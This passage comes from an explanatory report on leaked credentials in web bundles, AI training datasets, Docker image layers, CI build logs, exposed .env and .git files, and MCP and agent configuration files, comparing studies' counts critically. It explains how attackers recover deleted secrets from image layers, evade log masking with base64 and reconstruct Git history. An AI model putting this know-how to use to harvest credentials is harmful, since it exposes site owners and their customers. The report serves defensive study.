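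To prevent this, build tools include only settings whose names begin with an agreed prefix, such as NEXT_PUBLIC_. The protection fails if a developer gives a private key a public name, as one site's owner admitted doing with a Cloudflare token. It also failed on another site, where a plugin copied every setting into the bundle, including some the site's pages never used. If the web shop's developer had made either mistake, visitors could have read plum-Kettle-42 in a script even if she had never uploaded her .env file.

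The researchers say these exposures exist only in the compiled bundles, so a scan of source code would miss them. But they had no access to the sites' source code, so some of the same keys may be hardcoded there too. Their evidence for the cause comes from the owners. Of the 40 who explained what had gone wrong, eight blamed bundling, one of the most common answers.

Exposure also looks much more widespread when counted by site than by credential, largely because many sites load the same outside scripts. The 1,748 credentials appeared on 9,804 sites, and one provider's script accounted for 3,752 exposures of a single credential.

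On average, the live credentials had been visible for 12 months, according to older copies of the same pages. This average again covers only credentials that still worked, so it leaves out keys that owners had revoked before September 2025. It also doesn't count the time that keys went on working after that.

### What happened after the warnings

Demir and colleagues then sent 9,746 emails about the exposed keys. More than half bounced, but the rest reached 1,729 domains. The researchers checked every day for two weeks, and once more after 172 days, whether the keys were still on the sites and whether they still worked.

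| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still on the sites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials still working | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Half of the credentials were gone from the pages within two weeks of the warning emails. Without a warning, about 10% disappeared in the first month. There was no control group, so the comparison isn't exact, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

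Revocation was slower, and the number of working credentials fell by only 26% in two weeks. Some owners apparently thought that removing the key was enough, although anyone who had saved the page could still use it. Others may not have been able to replace a key quickly because several of their systems used it. Revocation also varied widely by service, with owners revoking 55% of the AWS keys but only one Telegram token.

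By day 172 the number of credentials on the sites had gone back up, which the researchers attribute to developers accidentally republishing them. The number still working had dropped to 56% of the original. That is a far better result than on GitLab and Bitbucket, where 80.9% of secrets survived six months after a warning, but the 56% figure may be too low. Some working keys had failed the researchers' tests because services blocked the tests, and any further blocks by day 172 would look like revocations.

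Some owners saw no need to act. One explained that its AWS key was public on purpose and could only add records to a single data stream. Several others said their keys were safe but had given them broader permissions than they realised.

### Credentials in AI training data

Language models learn from collections of public text and code, which include any secrets in the original files. Truffle Security scanned 400 terabytes of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found 11,908 live keys. It repeats this figure in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days*. Demir and colleagues object that the archive holds only each page's initial response, so it misses keys in scripts that load later, and that the count includes keys meant for public use.

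In a much larger scan in 2026, Truffle Security copied about 815,000 public datasets from Hugging Face and tested every credential it found (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). The scan finished cleanly for about 670,000 datasets. It found 221,303 unique live credentials in 6,003 datasets, less than 1% of the total.

The scans of Common Crawl and Hugging Face both found about 30 live credentials per terabyte. The match is probably a coincidence, because Common Crawl consists of web pages, while Hugging Face also hosts large amounts of other material.

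Again, whether a credential still worked depended on its issuer. Ayrey reports that 6,121 of 6,802 MongoDB logins (90%) still worked, while a specific check for npm tokens and tokens from PyPI, the main site for Python packages, found none that did.

Most of the credentials had leaked somewhere else first. People who build datasets copy from older ones, so 44% of the live credentials appeared in more than one dataset and 19,380 appeared in at least ten. Somebody pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, into a ChatGPT conversation. A public collection of chat logs included the conversation, and the key is now in 1,131 datasets.

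Because of this copying, the 221,303 credentials from Hugging Face and the 543,699 from GitHub must overlap, so adding the two figures would count some credentials twice. Earlier versions of The Stack and datasets copied from them alone contain 51,571 of the live credentials on Hugging Face. Truffle Security hasn't published the size of the overlap. Its blog now describes a programme that tracks 1.4 million live secrets and works with issuers to revoke them.

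Truffle Security warns that models trained on hardcoded secrets learn to write them. Models would learn this habit just as well from dead or made-up keys as from live ones, so a count of live keys is the wrong measure of that risk. The scans also don't show that a model trained on these files can repeat a working key.

### Secrets that nobody can test

GitGuardian argues against relying on live tests. Each service needs its own test, and the company has found more than 1,270 providers that issue keys. Services change how their keys work, new services keep appearing, and a password for a company's internal system can't be tested from outside. GitGuardian says that a security team that deals only with secrets it can confirm as live will miss 46% of the critical ones, and that about half of the secrets it does deal with will have little security impact.

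These percentages depend on GitGuardian's own risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, with 85 or more counted as critical, and combines clues such as where a secret appears. GitGuardian sells the product that does the scoring, and nobody outside the company has checked whether secrets with high scores cause more harm. Judging by the same score, most untestable secrets seem to matter less. Of the 1.3 million that GitGuardian can't check on its customers' platform, 17,000 are critical and another 80,000 are high risk, about 7% in total.

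The objection is still right about what to fix first. A company that finds its main database password in a public file should change it, whether or not a scanner can log in. But counts of live credentials are valid as long as readers treat them as minimums. Truffle Security found 543,699 credentials in The Stack v3 that worked on the day of the test, and some of those it could not check may have worked too.

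Some secrets can be checked even when there is no issuer to ask. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with the public logs of website certificates. Without logging in anywhere, they matched 4.5% of the keys to trusted certificates and found that 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025. An attacker with the key to a valid certificate could have impersonated its website.

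The survival rates of tested credentials are a poor guide to those of untested ones. Internal passwords have no issuer watching GitHub for leaks, so they may last as long as the PostgreSQL passwords, which mostly still worked, and much longer than npm tokens. But many of them open systems that a stranger can't reach over the internet, though a program already running inside the company's network often can.

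## Secrets in container images and build logs

A developer who keeps a secret out of her repository can still publish it in a container image or a build log. Git skips the files listed in .gitignore, but Docker, which builds container images, uses a separate list called .dockerignore. A developer who hasn't written one may copy her whole project folder into the image. Build logs are even harder to control, because any program that runs during a test can print a secret.

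### How a deleted file stays in an image

Docker builds an image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. The web shop's, which copied the whole project folder and then deleted .env, could have just three lines:

```
FROM node:22
COPY . /app
RUN rm /app/.env
```

The FROM line fetches a ready-made base image that can run JavaScript. The COPY line adds a layer that includes .env and its password, plum-Kettle-42, and the RUN line adds another layer on top.

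Since the COPY layer can't change, deleting .env only adds an empty marker file, .wh..env, to the new layer. When the container starts, Docker stacks the layers and hides any file that has such a marker in a higher layer.

The password is easy to recover. Images are stored on servers called registries, the largest of which is Docker Hub. A registry provides a list of an image's layers on request, and each layer is an ordinary archive that people can download and unpack separately. In a scan by the security company Binarly, described in the talk *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, Pagani and Ivanov (2026) searched each layer individually to also find files that a later layer had deleted.

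Deleting a file keeps it out of the image only if the same RUN line created it, because Docker saves the layer when the line finishes. A file added by an earlier COPY stays in that earlier layer. Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* (2025) recommends teaching developers this, but keeping the secret out of the build is safer. The shop's developer could add .env to .dockerignore and supply the password when the container starts.

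### Private keys in 8.5% of images

Dahlmanns and colleagues carried out the main academic study of secrets in images, using data from 2022. Docker Hub has no public list of its images, so they searched for the names of popular technologies and communication protocols, plus protocols used in industrial equipment. They took one image from each repository they found, normally the latest version. They also scanned the internet for other registries that let anyone download images, and found 8,076. They analysed 337,171 images, about 56,000 of them from these open registries.

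The search terms may have biased the sample. An image for a server that accepts encrypted connections needs a private key, while an image for data analysis usually doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that their leak rate could be too high for Docker Hub as a whole, though they believe it is of the right magnitude.

Most of the strings that matched the researchers' patterns were not real leaks. The most common match was an example Amazon key from a library's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times. To exclude private keys used only for software tests, the researchers removed keys on a public list of known test keys, keys in folders that contained mostly test keys, and keys in places where libraries normally store their files. This left 52,107 of 62,282 distinct private keys.

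The researchers filtered API secrets much more strictly than private keys. They dropped strings that contained words like EXAMPLE or sequences that turned up unusually often, some of which were DNA data. They also discarded everything found by their loosest patterns, accepting that they would lose some real secrets. This left 2,880 of 74,460 distinct candidate cloud credentials in image files. Across all services, the study counted 3,158 API secrets. Private keys outnumber them by 16 to 1, partly because a key's header line makes it much easier to recognise.

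After filtering, 28,621 images (8.5%) contained at least one secret. The rate was 9.0% on Docker Hub and 6.3% in the open registries. The researchers suggest that people who run their own registry may know more about security. But they limited themselves to 250 MB of randomly chosen layers per registry in each of two scans, so they must have missed any secrets in the layers they skipped.

About 30% of the private keys came from layers in which the image's creator had installed OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a machine remotely. Installing it automatically creates a *host key*, which the machine uses to prove its identity to computers that connect to it. When a Dockerfile installs OpenSSH, the key becomes part of the image, and everyone who downloads the image gets the same one. API secrets mostly came from files that people had copied in.

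A stolen SSH host key lets a thief who can intercept a connection impersonate the server, but only if a server uses that key. It doesn't let the thief log in to anything. Dahlmanns and colleagues found 11,942 SSH host keys in the images, but only 77 of them were in use, on 240 servers.

### 275,269 hosts with a leaked key

Researchers can check whether a private key is in use without logging in, because a server that uses the key sends the matching public key to every visitor. Dahlmanns and colleagues compared the public keys that match leaked private keys with a database of internet scans and found 275,269 hosts that were using a leaked key in October 2022.

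The hosts using leaked private keys shared just 740 keys, or 1.4% of the private keys in the study. Most of these hosts were web servers, 213,573 in all, which used 515 keys. The researchers conclude that a few Docker images led to many compromised deployments.

A match shows that strangers have the server's key, but not that the key came from the image. Pagani and Ivanov repeated the comparison in 2026 and found 583 leaked keys on 200,262 hosts. Roughly 80,000 of those hosts used one of two keys that Huawei and Ubee had built into network devices. Many of the SSH matches came from a public collection of known bad keys that somebody had included in an image, so the devices would have been just as exposed without that image.

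Dahlmanns and colleagues had removed many known test keys, which may be why they found so few SSH servers. Some of the web servers they found could still be devices with factory keys. In other cases, the key probably came from the image. Pagani and Ivanov found 17,500 hosts using a default key that one messaging software provider had shipped and expected users to replace.

The number of hosts also overstates the immediate danger. Many of the web servers in the 2026 scan had expired certificates, which browsers warn about or reject. Dahlmanns and colleagues found 1,060 compromised certificates from public authorities, of which 141 were still valid when the team downloaded the image layer.

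### Larger scans of Docker Hub

GitGuardian's *Fresh from the Docks* describes a much larger scan from the last quarter of 2024. Docker Hub shows at most 10,000 results per search, so the company kept adding letters to its search terms until each search returned fewer than that. After two weeks it had a list of more than 9 million repositories belonging to about 3 million users. It scanned nearly 15 million images, with at most five versions from each repository.

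GitGuardian found 1.2 million unique secrets in about 3 million images, or 20% of the images it scanned. That is more than twice the rate in the earlier academic study, even though GitGuardian skipped layers larger than 45 MB and all layers created by RUN lines. Most of the private keys in the academic study came from RUN layers, so the two scans counted largely different secrets, and neither percentage covers everything an image may contain.

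GitGuardian could test 500,000 of the secrets, and 100,000 of those worked. The working secrets were in 170,000 images, or 1.2% of the total. This figure is more useful than the 20% to someone who downloads an image, but it leaves out working secrets that GitGuardian couldn't test.

Over 7,000 of the live credentials were Amazon keys. Such keys tend to stop working sooner on public GitHub, and GitGuardian attributes the difference to GitHub's practice of notifying the companies that issued them. About 60% of the live credentials dated from before 2024.

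Of all the secrets, 99% appeared only in layers, meaning that they were in the image's files and not in its configuration, a small separate file that records the build instructions and environment variables. This doesn't imply that developers had tried to delete them. A thief who reads only the configurations would miss nearly all the secrets but could check millions of images with very little effort.

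Pagani and Ivanov processed seven times as much data, 350 TB, and found only 199 live credentials. They chose about 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, including popular ones and those of large companies and their developers. The scan flagged 98,816 unique candidate secrets with recognisable formats, but more than 50,000 of these were login tokens from seven files of application data.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Binarly's list of live credentials covers nine types and includes no database passwords, which explains part of the gap. But both scans tested Amazon keys. If GitGuardian's 7,000 Amazon keys had been spread evenly over 3 million users, 90,000 accounts would have had about 210, but Binarly found five. Large companies may look after their keys better than the average user, and some owners may have revoked keys since 2024. Nobody has tested the same images with both methods.

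Binarly's scan also flagged 695,376 generic candidates. Pagani and Ivanov picked 10,983 of these to represent different kinds of string and file, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 classified 14.5% of them as real secrets. On 100 human-labelled examples, the model had 96% recall and 98% precision. The 14.5% rate may not hold for the other candidates, because the researchers removed near-duplicates and didn't choose the sample at random. Still, the result suggests that Docker Hub has far more usable secrets than the 199 that Binarly confirmed.

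AI services accounted for 81 of those 199, including 54 OpenAI keys. A scan by Flare, a company that monitors leaked data, also found many AI keys. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) reports 10,456 images with exposed keys among those uploaded in November 2025, and almost 4,000 keys for AI models. But seven of the 15 key types on Flare's initial list belonged to AI services, so the scan was especially likely to find AI keys. The 10,456 also can't be converted into a leak rate without the total number of images uploaded that month.

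The shop's developer copied a .env file, which Morag names as one of the most frequent mistakes. According to the summary of the findings, 75% of developers failed to revoke their keys. According to the main text, about 25% removed the secret from the image within two days, but most of those keys kept working. The 75% may therefore be the developers who removed nothing, in which case the share who failed to revoke their keys would be higher.

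A loose definition of a secret can change these counts more than any difference between images. Security Affairs' *Thousands of secrets lurk in app images on Docker Hub* describes an older scan by the news site Cybernews that counted internal web addresses as secrets. The scan found 48,481 unique secrets in 5,493 images, or nearly nine per image, about 100 times GitGuardian's average.

### Registries and GitLab servers left open

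Some companies run their own registry or their own GitLab server, which hosts code much as GitHub does. In 2025, GitGuardian looked for registries and GitLab servers that anyone on the internet could read. Its scan covered 67,000 GitLab repositories and 225,000 images from 4,500 registries (Ferry and Valadon, 2025, *Secrets At Sea*).

| | Docker images | GitLab repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a secret | 18% | 12% |
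| Secrets found | 23,000 | 57,000 |
| Share of secrets that worked | 15% | 12% |
| Cloud credentials that worked | 60% of 800 | 47% of 1,200 |
| Database and storage credentials that worked | 32% of 1,000 | 4% of 3,100 |
| Code-hosting credentials that worked | 40% of 130 | 2% of 930 |

GitGuardian concludes that credentials are more likely to work the closer they are to production, the systems that customers use. This is plausible, since a container needs working passwords to run, while a repository can be full of old ones. But the three credential types in the table make up only about a tenth of the working secrets from GitLab and a quarter of those from Docker. Across all types, the shares that worked were 15% and 12%, a small difference.

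The database figures also depend on which servers GitGuardian could reach. Ferry and Valadon report that 80% of the database checks failed, which they attribute to the databases being on internal networks. If the images contained more addresses of public databases than the repositories did, that alone could produce a gap like the one between 32% and 4%.

GitGuardian reports that 60% of the registries in the scan leaked secrets, but 2,269 out of 4,500 is 50%. It also reports leaks on 10% of GitLab servers (3,983 of about 39,000), but only 11,000 of those servers were public, and about 36% of the public ones had a leak.

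About 18% of the registries went offline within weeks of the scan, but in several cases the exposed credentials kept working, so closing a registry isn't enough to make its passwords safe.

### How masking works and how it fails

Build logs have a protection that images lack, called masking. The owner of a project stores its secrets in the CI service's settings, and the service passes them to the runner for each build. Before the runner writes each line to the log, it searches the line for the stored values and replaces any it finds, usually with asterisks.

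Masking can fail when a secret is printed in a different form from the stored value. Suppose the shop's developer stores the whole connection string as a secret. The runner hides the full string if a failing test prints it, but if the test prints only the password, plum-Kettle-42, the password stays visible in the log.

Encoding causes the same problem. In base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, the password becomes cGx1bS1LZXR0bGUtNDI=. Anyone can easily decode that, but a runner that searches only for the original characters will miss it. A password hardcoded in a test file isn't in the CI service's settings, so the runner has nothing to compare it with.

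Researchers have seen several of these failures on Travis CI, a service that many open-source projects used. Aqua Security's *Public Travis CI Logs (Still) Expose Users to Cyber Attacks* reports that Travis CI often masked values labelled "github_token" but missed about 20 variations of that name. *Does Travis CI leak secrets in 2023?* (Rahal, 2023), a study for Truffle Security, traced most leaks to the step that sets environment variables. Owners could choose to display a variable in the log, and most who did probably didn't understand the risk. Most of the other leaks involved secrets in structured data such as JSON.

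### From 73,000 credentials to 80

These two studies of Travis CI are only a year apart, but their totals differ enormously.

| | Aqua Security, 2022 | Rahal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs examined | about 3.4 million | 4.7 million |
| Age of the logs | up to nine years | up to one year |
| What it counted | credentials found | unique credentials that worked |
| Result | about 73,000 | 80, in 6,690 logs |

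Travis CI numbered its logs in order, so anyone could request them one by one without an account. Aqua, which sells security software, made about 8 million requests, roughly 1% of the available range. It reports that 42% of random requests returned a log, which gives the 3.4 million logs in the table. Rahal downloaded every public log that hadn't expired.

Per log, Aqua found nearly 1,300 times as many credentials as Rahal. Most of this gap comes from the change of unit. Rahal's 80 secrets appeared in an average of 84 logs each, because the same projects printed the same secrets in build after build. With all the logs available, Rahal could count each secret once. In a random 1% sample, a secret that appears in 84 logs will turn up about once on average. Aqua doesn't say whether it removed duplicates, but a sample this thin would contain fairly few of them. Its count is therefore closer in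 kind to Rahal's 6,690 logs than to the 80 secrets:

6,690 / 4.7 million = 1.4 per 1,000 logs

Aqua also didn't test the credentials itself. Some of the companies that issued them checked and found that at least 50% still worked, while Aqua assumed that at least 10% to 20% of the GitHub tokens did. If 10% to 50% of all 73,000 credentials worked, Aqua's logs had 2.2 to 10.9 working credentials per 1,000, or about 1.5 to 8 times Rahal's rate.

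So the change of unit accounts for a factor of more than 150, and everything else for a factor of about 8 at most. The estimate is rough. If a few projects produced most of the 6,690 logs, Aqua would have had more duplicates to remove, which would have lowered its count. But Aqua may have counted several credentials in one log, which would make the remaining gap look too large.

Between the studies, Travis CI announced in September 2022 that it would delete logs after 365 days, and in January 2023 it began using two scanners, one of them Aqua's own Trivy, to censor secrets that masking had missed.

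Deleting old logs can't explain much of a gap in leaks *per log*, unless the old logs had far more leaks each than the new ones. But it greatly reduced the number of logs a thief could read. Aqua's sample implies an archive of about 320 million readable logs, while Rahal found 4.7 million, or 1.5% as many. Part of that drop came from Travis CI retiring its old website, whose logs were no longer available.

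The new scanners could account for some or all of the remaining factor. Rahal's tool also reported only credentials it could test, so it would have missed some that Aqua's would have flagged. Rahal did the study in the summer of 2023, when roughly half of the available logs predated the scanners. Comparing the two halves would have been a good test of the scanners' effect, but Rahal doesn't report a comparison.

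6,690 logs still contained a working credential, so Rahal overstates the result in calling it an almost complete elimination of leaks. However, revoking just 80 credentials would have made all of those logs harmless.

### GitHub Actions and the tj-actions attack

GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, is now a more important source of build logs. There seems to be no published count of secrets across all its public logs, and the best available numbers come from one attack. *GHALogs* (2025), a large academic dataset of GitHub Actions runs, might make a broad sample possible.

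In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable build step that lists the files a developer has changed. The new version searched the build machine's memory for values labelled as secret. It encoded them twice in base64 so that masking wouldn't hide them, then printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public.

The security company Endor Labs counted how many repositories the attack reached. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives its results:

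| Repositories | Number |
|---|---|
| Referred to the altered step | 5,416 |
| Ran it during the period of the attack | 614 |
| Printed secrets in their logs | 218 |

Even among the repositories that ran the step, only 36% leaked anything. Some were protected because they specified an exact commit of the step, which the attacker couldn't change. The others used a version label such as v35, and the attacker moved all the labels to the malicious commit. Projects that ran the step before their label moved were also unaffected.

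GitGuardian (2025) separately counted 1,104 runs during the attack, 276 of which showed signs of the malicious code. Owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, as security experts had advised. If those runs are among the 1,104, as the totals suggest, and the attack affected them at the same rate as the rest, about 360 runs were affected. The total could well be higher, because owners who had found secrets in their logs were probably quicker to delete them.

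The logs that GitGuardian could read contained 603 secrets. Of these, 466 (77%) were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for each run, and the other 137 included Amazon keys and Docker Hub logins. When the company tested the 603 secrets, it could confirm only 1% as working.

Neither count covers the whole incident. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five other build steps, from the reviewdog project, that may also have been affected. They were at risk for just under two hours on 11 March. The numbers also can't serve as a normal leak rate for GitHub Actions, because the attacker's code printed every secret it could find in the runners' memory, whereas an ordinary log exposes only the secrets that somebody printed by mistake.

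### Tokens that expire before the scan

The temporary tokens are the main reason the damage from tj-actions looks limited. Endor Labs explained in SC Media UK's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* that a thief has to use such a token while the build is still running. GitGuardian thinks the attacker would have struggled to collect tokens from thousands of logs that quickly.

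An attacker who watches one project closely has a better chance. Palo Alto Networks' *ArtiPACKED* describes projects that uploaded the log of a popular code-checking tool as a build artifact, a file that a CI run saves for later use. The log contained the repository's tokens, and an attacker who downloaded it before the build finished could have used them.

Container images can also expose tokens that work only briefly. Pagani and Ivanov found images that contained temporary GitLab tokens from the builds that produced them. These builds published the image before they finished, so for a short time anyone who downloaded it had a working token. The next build then published a new one. A scanner that tests the image months later will find only expired tokens, even if thieves had many chances to use them.

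## Secrets in environment files and AI agent configuration

Developers use environment files to keep secrets out of code. The files rely on environment variables, named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. The web shop's code can read DATABASE_URL without containing the password, so the same code works with a test database on a laptop and the real one on a server. Many developers collect these values in a .env file, which a small library loads at startup. The practice caught on after Docker appeared in 2013, according to *Unleashing Chaos*, a report by de Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro.

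Putting a secret in an environment file takes it out of the code but leaves it in plain text in the same folder. De Oliveira and Fiser read the documentation of five popular libraries for loading these files and found that it mostly encouraged developers to store secrets in them. The documentation for four of the five also suggested listing the file in .gitignore. That helps prevent an accidental commit, but it doesn't stop a build from copying the file into a container image or a website's scripts.

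A misconfigured web server can also send the file to anyone who requests it. If the shop's developer uploads her whole project to the folder that the server publishes, a request for /.env returns the file containing the password, just as a request for /logo.png returns the logo. Administrators can block requests for hidden files, but a rule for .env alone may miss copies such as .env.bak, which *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026) describes as a common leftover.

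The same mistake can expose the .git folder, where Git keeps a project's history. A visitor who can read that folder can often reconstruct every committed version of the project, including an .env file the owner deleted years ago.

### Git folders on live websites

In August 2026, news sites reported that researchers had found 28,000 Git repositories open to anyone on the internet. The original research supports a much weaker claim than the summary of Abdullahi's *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials* (2026), which says the repositories contain active credentials for Amazon, Stripe, OpenAI and GitHub.

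That research comes from *We found 28,000 .git repos sitting wide open. Here's what was inside*, which Steer wrote for Intruder, a company that sells scans for such exposures. Steer started with 40 million website names from certificate logs, choosing names that seemed likely to lead to a repository, such as those containing "app", "admin" or "dev". About 3.5 million had an active web service, and 28,000 of those (0.8%) exposed a .git folder.

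Web servers rarely list what a folder contains, so Steer's tool requests files that Git is known to create, such as HEAD, which records the current branch. These lead to the identifier of a recent commit. The tool downloads that commit, reads the identifier of the one before it, and works backwards through the history. It checks each version of each file against a set of patterns and saves only the matches. It also reads Git's local record of where branches used to point, which can lead to commits that the owner thought they had removed by rewriting the history.

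The scan found more than 400 Amazon keys, 123 OpenAI keys, 107 Stripe keys, 80 Telegram tokens and 17 GitHub tokens. Even if each came from a different repository, only about 2.6% of the 28,000 had one of these. Steer also found other kinds of secrets but doesn't give numbers for them.

Steer also doesn't give the share of credentials that worked, only that "many" did, including "a handful" of the Stripe keys and "several" of the GitHub tokens. The post calls all 107 Stripe keys "live", but Stripe uses that word for keys that handle real payments rather than tests, so a live key may have stopped working long ago. A handful out of 107 would be well below the 42% that Demir and colleagues measured for Stripe keys on web pages, which makes sense if many of Steer's keys came from old commits.

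Older scans found lower rates. Softpedia's *Misconfigured servers exposed database passwords, API keys* (2018) describes researcher Vladimir Smitka's search of more than 230 million domains. Leon checked the most visited websites on behalf of Truffle Security in *4,500 of the Top 1 Million Websites Leaked Source Code, Secrets*.

| Scan | Checked | Open .git folders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smitka, 2018 | 230 million domains | 390,000 | 0.17% |
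| Leon | 1 million most visited websites | 4,500 | 0.45% |
| Steer, 2026 | 3.5 million active hosts | 28,000 | 0.8% |

The table doesn't show that the problem is getting worse, because Steer picked names that were likely to have a repository and then dropped those without an active web service. As a share of all 40 million names, the rate is 0.07%.

*Nearly 5 Million Web Servers Found Exposing Git Metadata* (Mažonaitė, 2026), published by the VPN provider Mysterium VPN, reports a much higher count of 4,964,815 IP addresses with readable .git folders. It doesn't include how many addresses the company checked or how it checked them. At Steer's rate, that many exposed addresses would require about 620 million active web servers, or one for every seven possible IPv4 addresses. Counting addresses probably inflates the total, because one website can use many of them. Some servers also return an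 ordinary page for any requested path, and a simple scan would count those as exposed.

Mažonaitė also reports that 252,733 of the folders, about 5%, had a login in Git's own configuration file. This happens when a developer downloads a private repository using an address that includes a token, because Git saves the whole address:

```
[remote "origin"]
    url = https://deploy:DUMMY-TOKEN@github.com/example/shop.git
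```

Anyone who reads this file can try the token on the private repository. Mažonaitė calls the credentials active but does not describe testing them. NHIMG, which publishes research on machine credentials, cites a 2024 investigation by the security company Sysdig into an operation that had stolen more than 15,000 cloud credentials from exposed Git configuration files.

### Harvested environment files

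The best count of exposed .env files comes from scan results that attackers stored online without a password, which let Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examine them. Unit 42's *Leaked Environment Variables Allow Large-Scale Extortion Operation in Cloud Environments*, published in August 2024, describes how the attackers used stolen Amazon keys to run a scanning program in their victims' accounts. The program requested /.env from each of more than 230 million targets and looked for files that mentioned Mailgun, an email service.

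The attackers had copied files from at least 110,000 domains, or about one target in 2,100. The true rate of exposed files was probably higher, because the program searched for Mailgun users. The files contained more than 90,000 unique variables, including 1,185 Amazon access keys. Unit 42 didn't test the credentials and notes that some of the variables revealed only details of a company's systems.

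In another 2024 count, the news site Cybernews found 1,141,004 secrets in the environment files of 58,364 websites, nearly 20 per site. More than 27,000 of the sites exposed a database login, but only 12% of those databases were on a separate machine, according to BetaNews' *Tens of thousands of websites vulnerable to data breaches*. A database on the same machine as its website often accepts only local connections, so a stranger could plausibly have logged in over the internet at about 3,200 of the sites.

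De Oliveira and Fiser, also in 2024, report 677,426 secrets on 1,754 hosts. They included only hosts that exposed recognisable secrets, so their data can't be used to estimate how common such hosts are. About 98% of the secrets were either generic keys or JSON Web Tokens, which websites often use to keep a visitor logged in. Environment files were the most common source, with 605 of them. They reviewed the results by hand, but some false alarms seem to remain. For example, the list of sources includes jquery-ui.min.js, a public library for web pages that should not contain secrets.

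The highest figure again comes from Mysterium VPN, where Mažonaitė reports 12,088,677 IP addresses with readable environment files but gives no method. At the rate in Unit 42's data, finding that many would require scanning about 25 billion targets, nearly six times the number of IPv4 addresses. Even if the attackers had missed nine files out of ten, it would take 2.5 billion targets. *Scanning 2.6 Million Domains for Exposed .Env Files* (sdcat, 2022), an earlier and much smaller scan, also points to a lower rate. It found 135 database logins, or one for every 19,000 domains. The 12 million figure is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many websites leak secrets.

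Blocking access to an environment file doesn't protect its values once a program has loaded them. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes attackers who used a flaw in popular web software to break into 766 servers within 24 hours in 2026. Their script copied the environment variables of every running program and searched the disk for keys. It found database credentials on 91.5% of the servers, private keys for remote login on 78.2% and Amazon credentials on 25.6%. These servers all had the same flaw, so they aren't a random sample. But once the attackers could run commands, they needed no special technique to find the secrets, and an agent with similar access could have read them too.

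### Keys in MCP configuration

An agent connects to outside tools through small programs called MCP servers. Its MCP configuration file lists the servers to start and the settings each one needs, which often include a password or key. Suppose the shop's developer wants her agent to look up orders and read page designs from Figma, a design service. Her file might look like this, with a dummy Figma key and invented package names:

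```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["example-postgres-mcp"],
      "env": {
        "DATABASE_URI": "postgresql://shop:plum-Kettle-42@db.example.com/orders"
      }
    },
    "designs": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["example-figma-mcp", "--figma-api-key=DUMMY-KEY-123"]
    }
  }
}
```

Both entries are insecure. The password is in plain text in the file, even though the block named "env" looks like the recommended practice of using environment variables. The Figma key is on the command line, where other programs on the same machine can often see it. If she commits the file to give her colleagues the same tools, she exposes both secrets to everyone who can read the repository.

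GitGuardian found both patterns in official setup guides. A guide for Figma shows `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY` as a command-line argument, and examples for PostgreSQL put a full connection string under `DATABASE_URI`. A developer who follows them exactly ends up with a hardcoded secret. The guides plausibly cause many of the leaks, but GitGuardian hasn't measured how many developers copied the pattern from one. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* reports that the bad practices its researchers had seen with .env files have carried over to MCP configuration.

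GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in these files on public GitHub in 2025, less than 0.1% of all the new secrets it counted that year. The monthly number peaked in August and stayed high afterwards. GitGuardian's tests showed that 2,117 of the secrets (8.8%) worked, which is a minimum, as with other counts of live credentials.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a web page about the same research, lists the most common working credentials:

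| Credential | Share of working credentials |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 19.2% |
| PostgreSQL connection string | 14% |
| Firecrawl API key (collects web pages) | 11.9% |
| Perplexity API key (AI search) | 11.2% |
| Brave Search API key | 11% |

The same page also gives 14% as the PostgreSQL share of *all* secrets leaked in MCP files, which would be about 3,400 connection strings, while 14% of the working credentials is about 300. The smaller number is safer to use because it matches the heading of GitGuardian's list.

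Secrets in a file can be exposed even if the file is kept out of Git. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that stores credentials in plain text at predictable locations on a developer's machine, sometimes in files that every user of the machine can read. Backup software may also copy the files to the cloud.

Letting another company run the MCP servers moves the secrets to that company's systems. GitGuardian found that a flaw in Smithery, a popular MCP server hosting site, exposed a token with excessive permissions. With that token, an attacker could have run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and collected the keys of thousands of customers.

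### Settings and memory that agents save

Agents also save files, and these can contain secrets that nobody typed into a configuration file. Claude Code keeps a developer's personal settings for a project in settings.local.json, including commands the developer has approved for future use. If an approved command contains a password, the password can end up in the file.

*What Five Months of the Enterprise Good Samaritan Program Taught Us* reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 secrets in these files in 23,276 public GitHub repositories, and that 5,343 of them (17%) worked when it found them. GitGuardian also found 613 secrets in the same kind of file in Docker Hub images, 99 of which worked. The share that worked is about twice as high as for MCP configuration. This may be because people usually approve commands they want to run, so an approved command is more likely to contain a real credential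 than an example copied from a guide.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, saves much more. Its workspace is a folder where the agent carries out tasks and keeps its long-term memory. The developers designed this folder as a Git repository so that users could back it up and synchronise it between machines. If a user mentions a password and the agent saves it to memory, the next backup can include it.

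Moltbot's documentation tells users to keep the repository private, but some publish it. GitGuardian's *Moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets* reports 181 unique secrets, detected from November 2025 to early 2026, in public repositories with "clawdbot" or "moltbot" in their names. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

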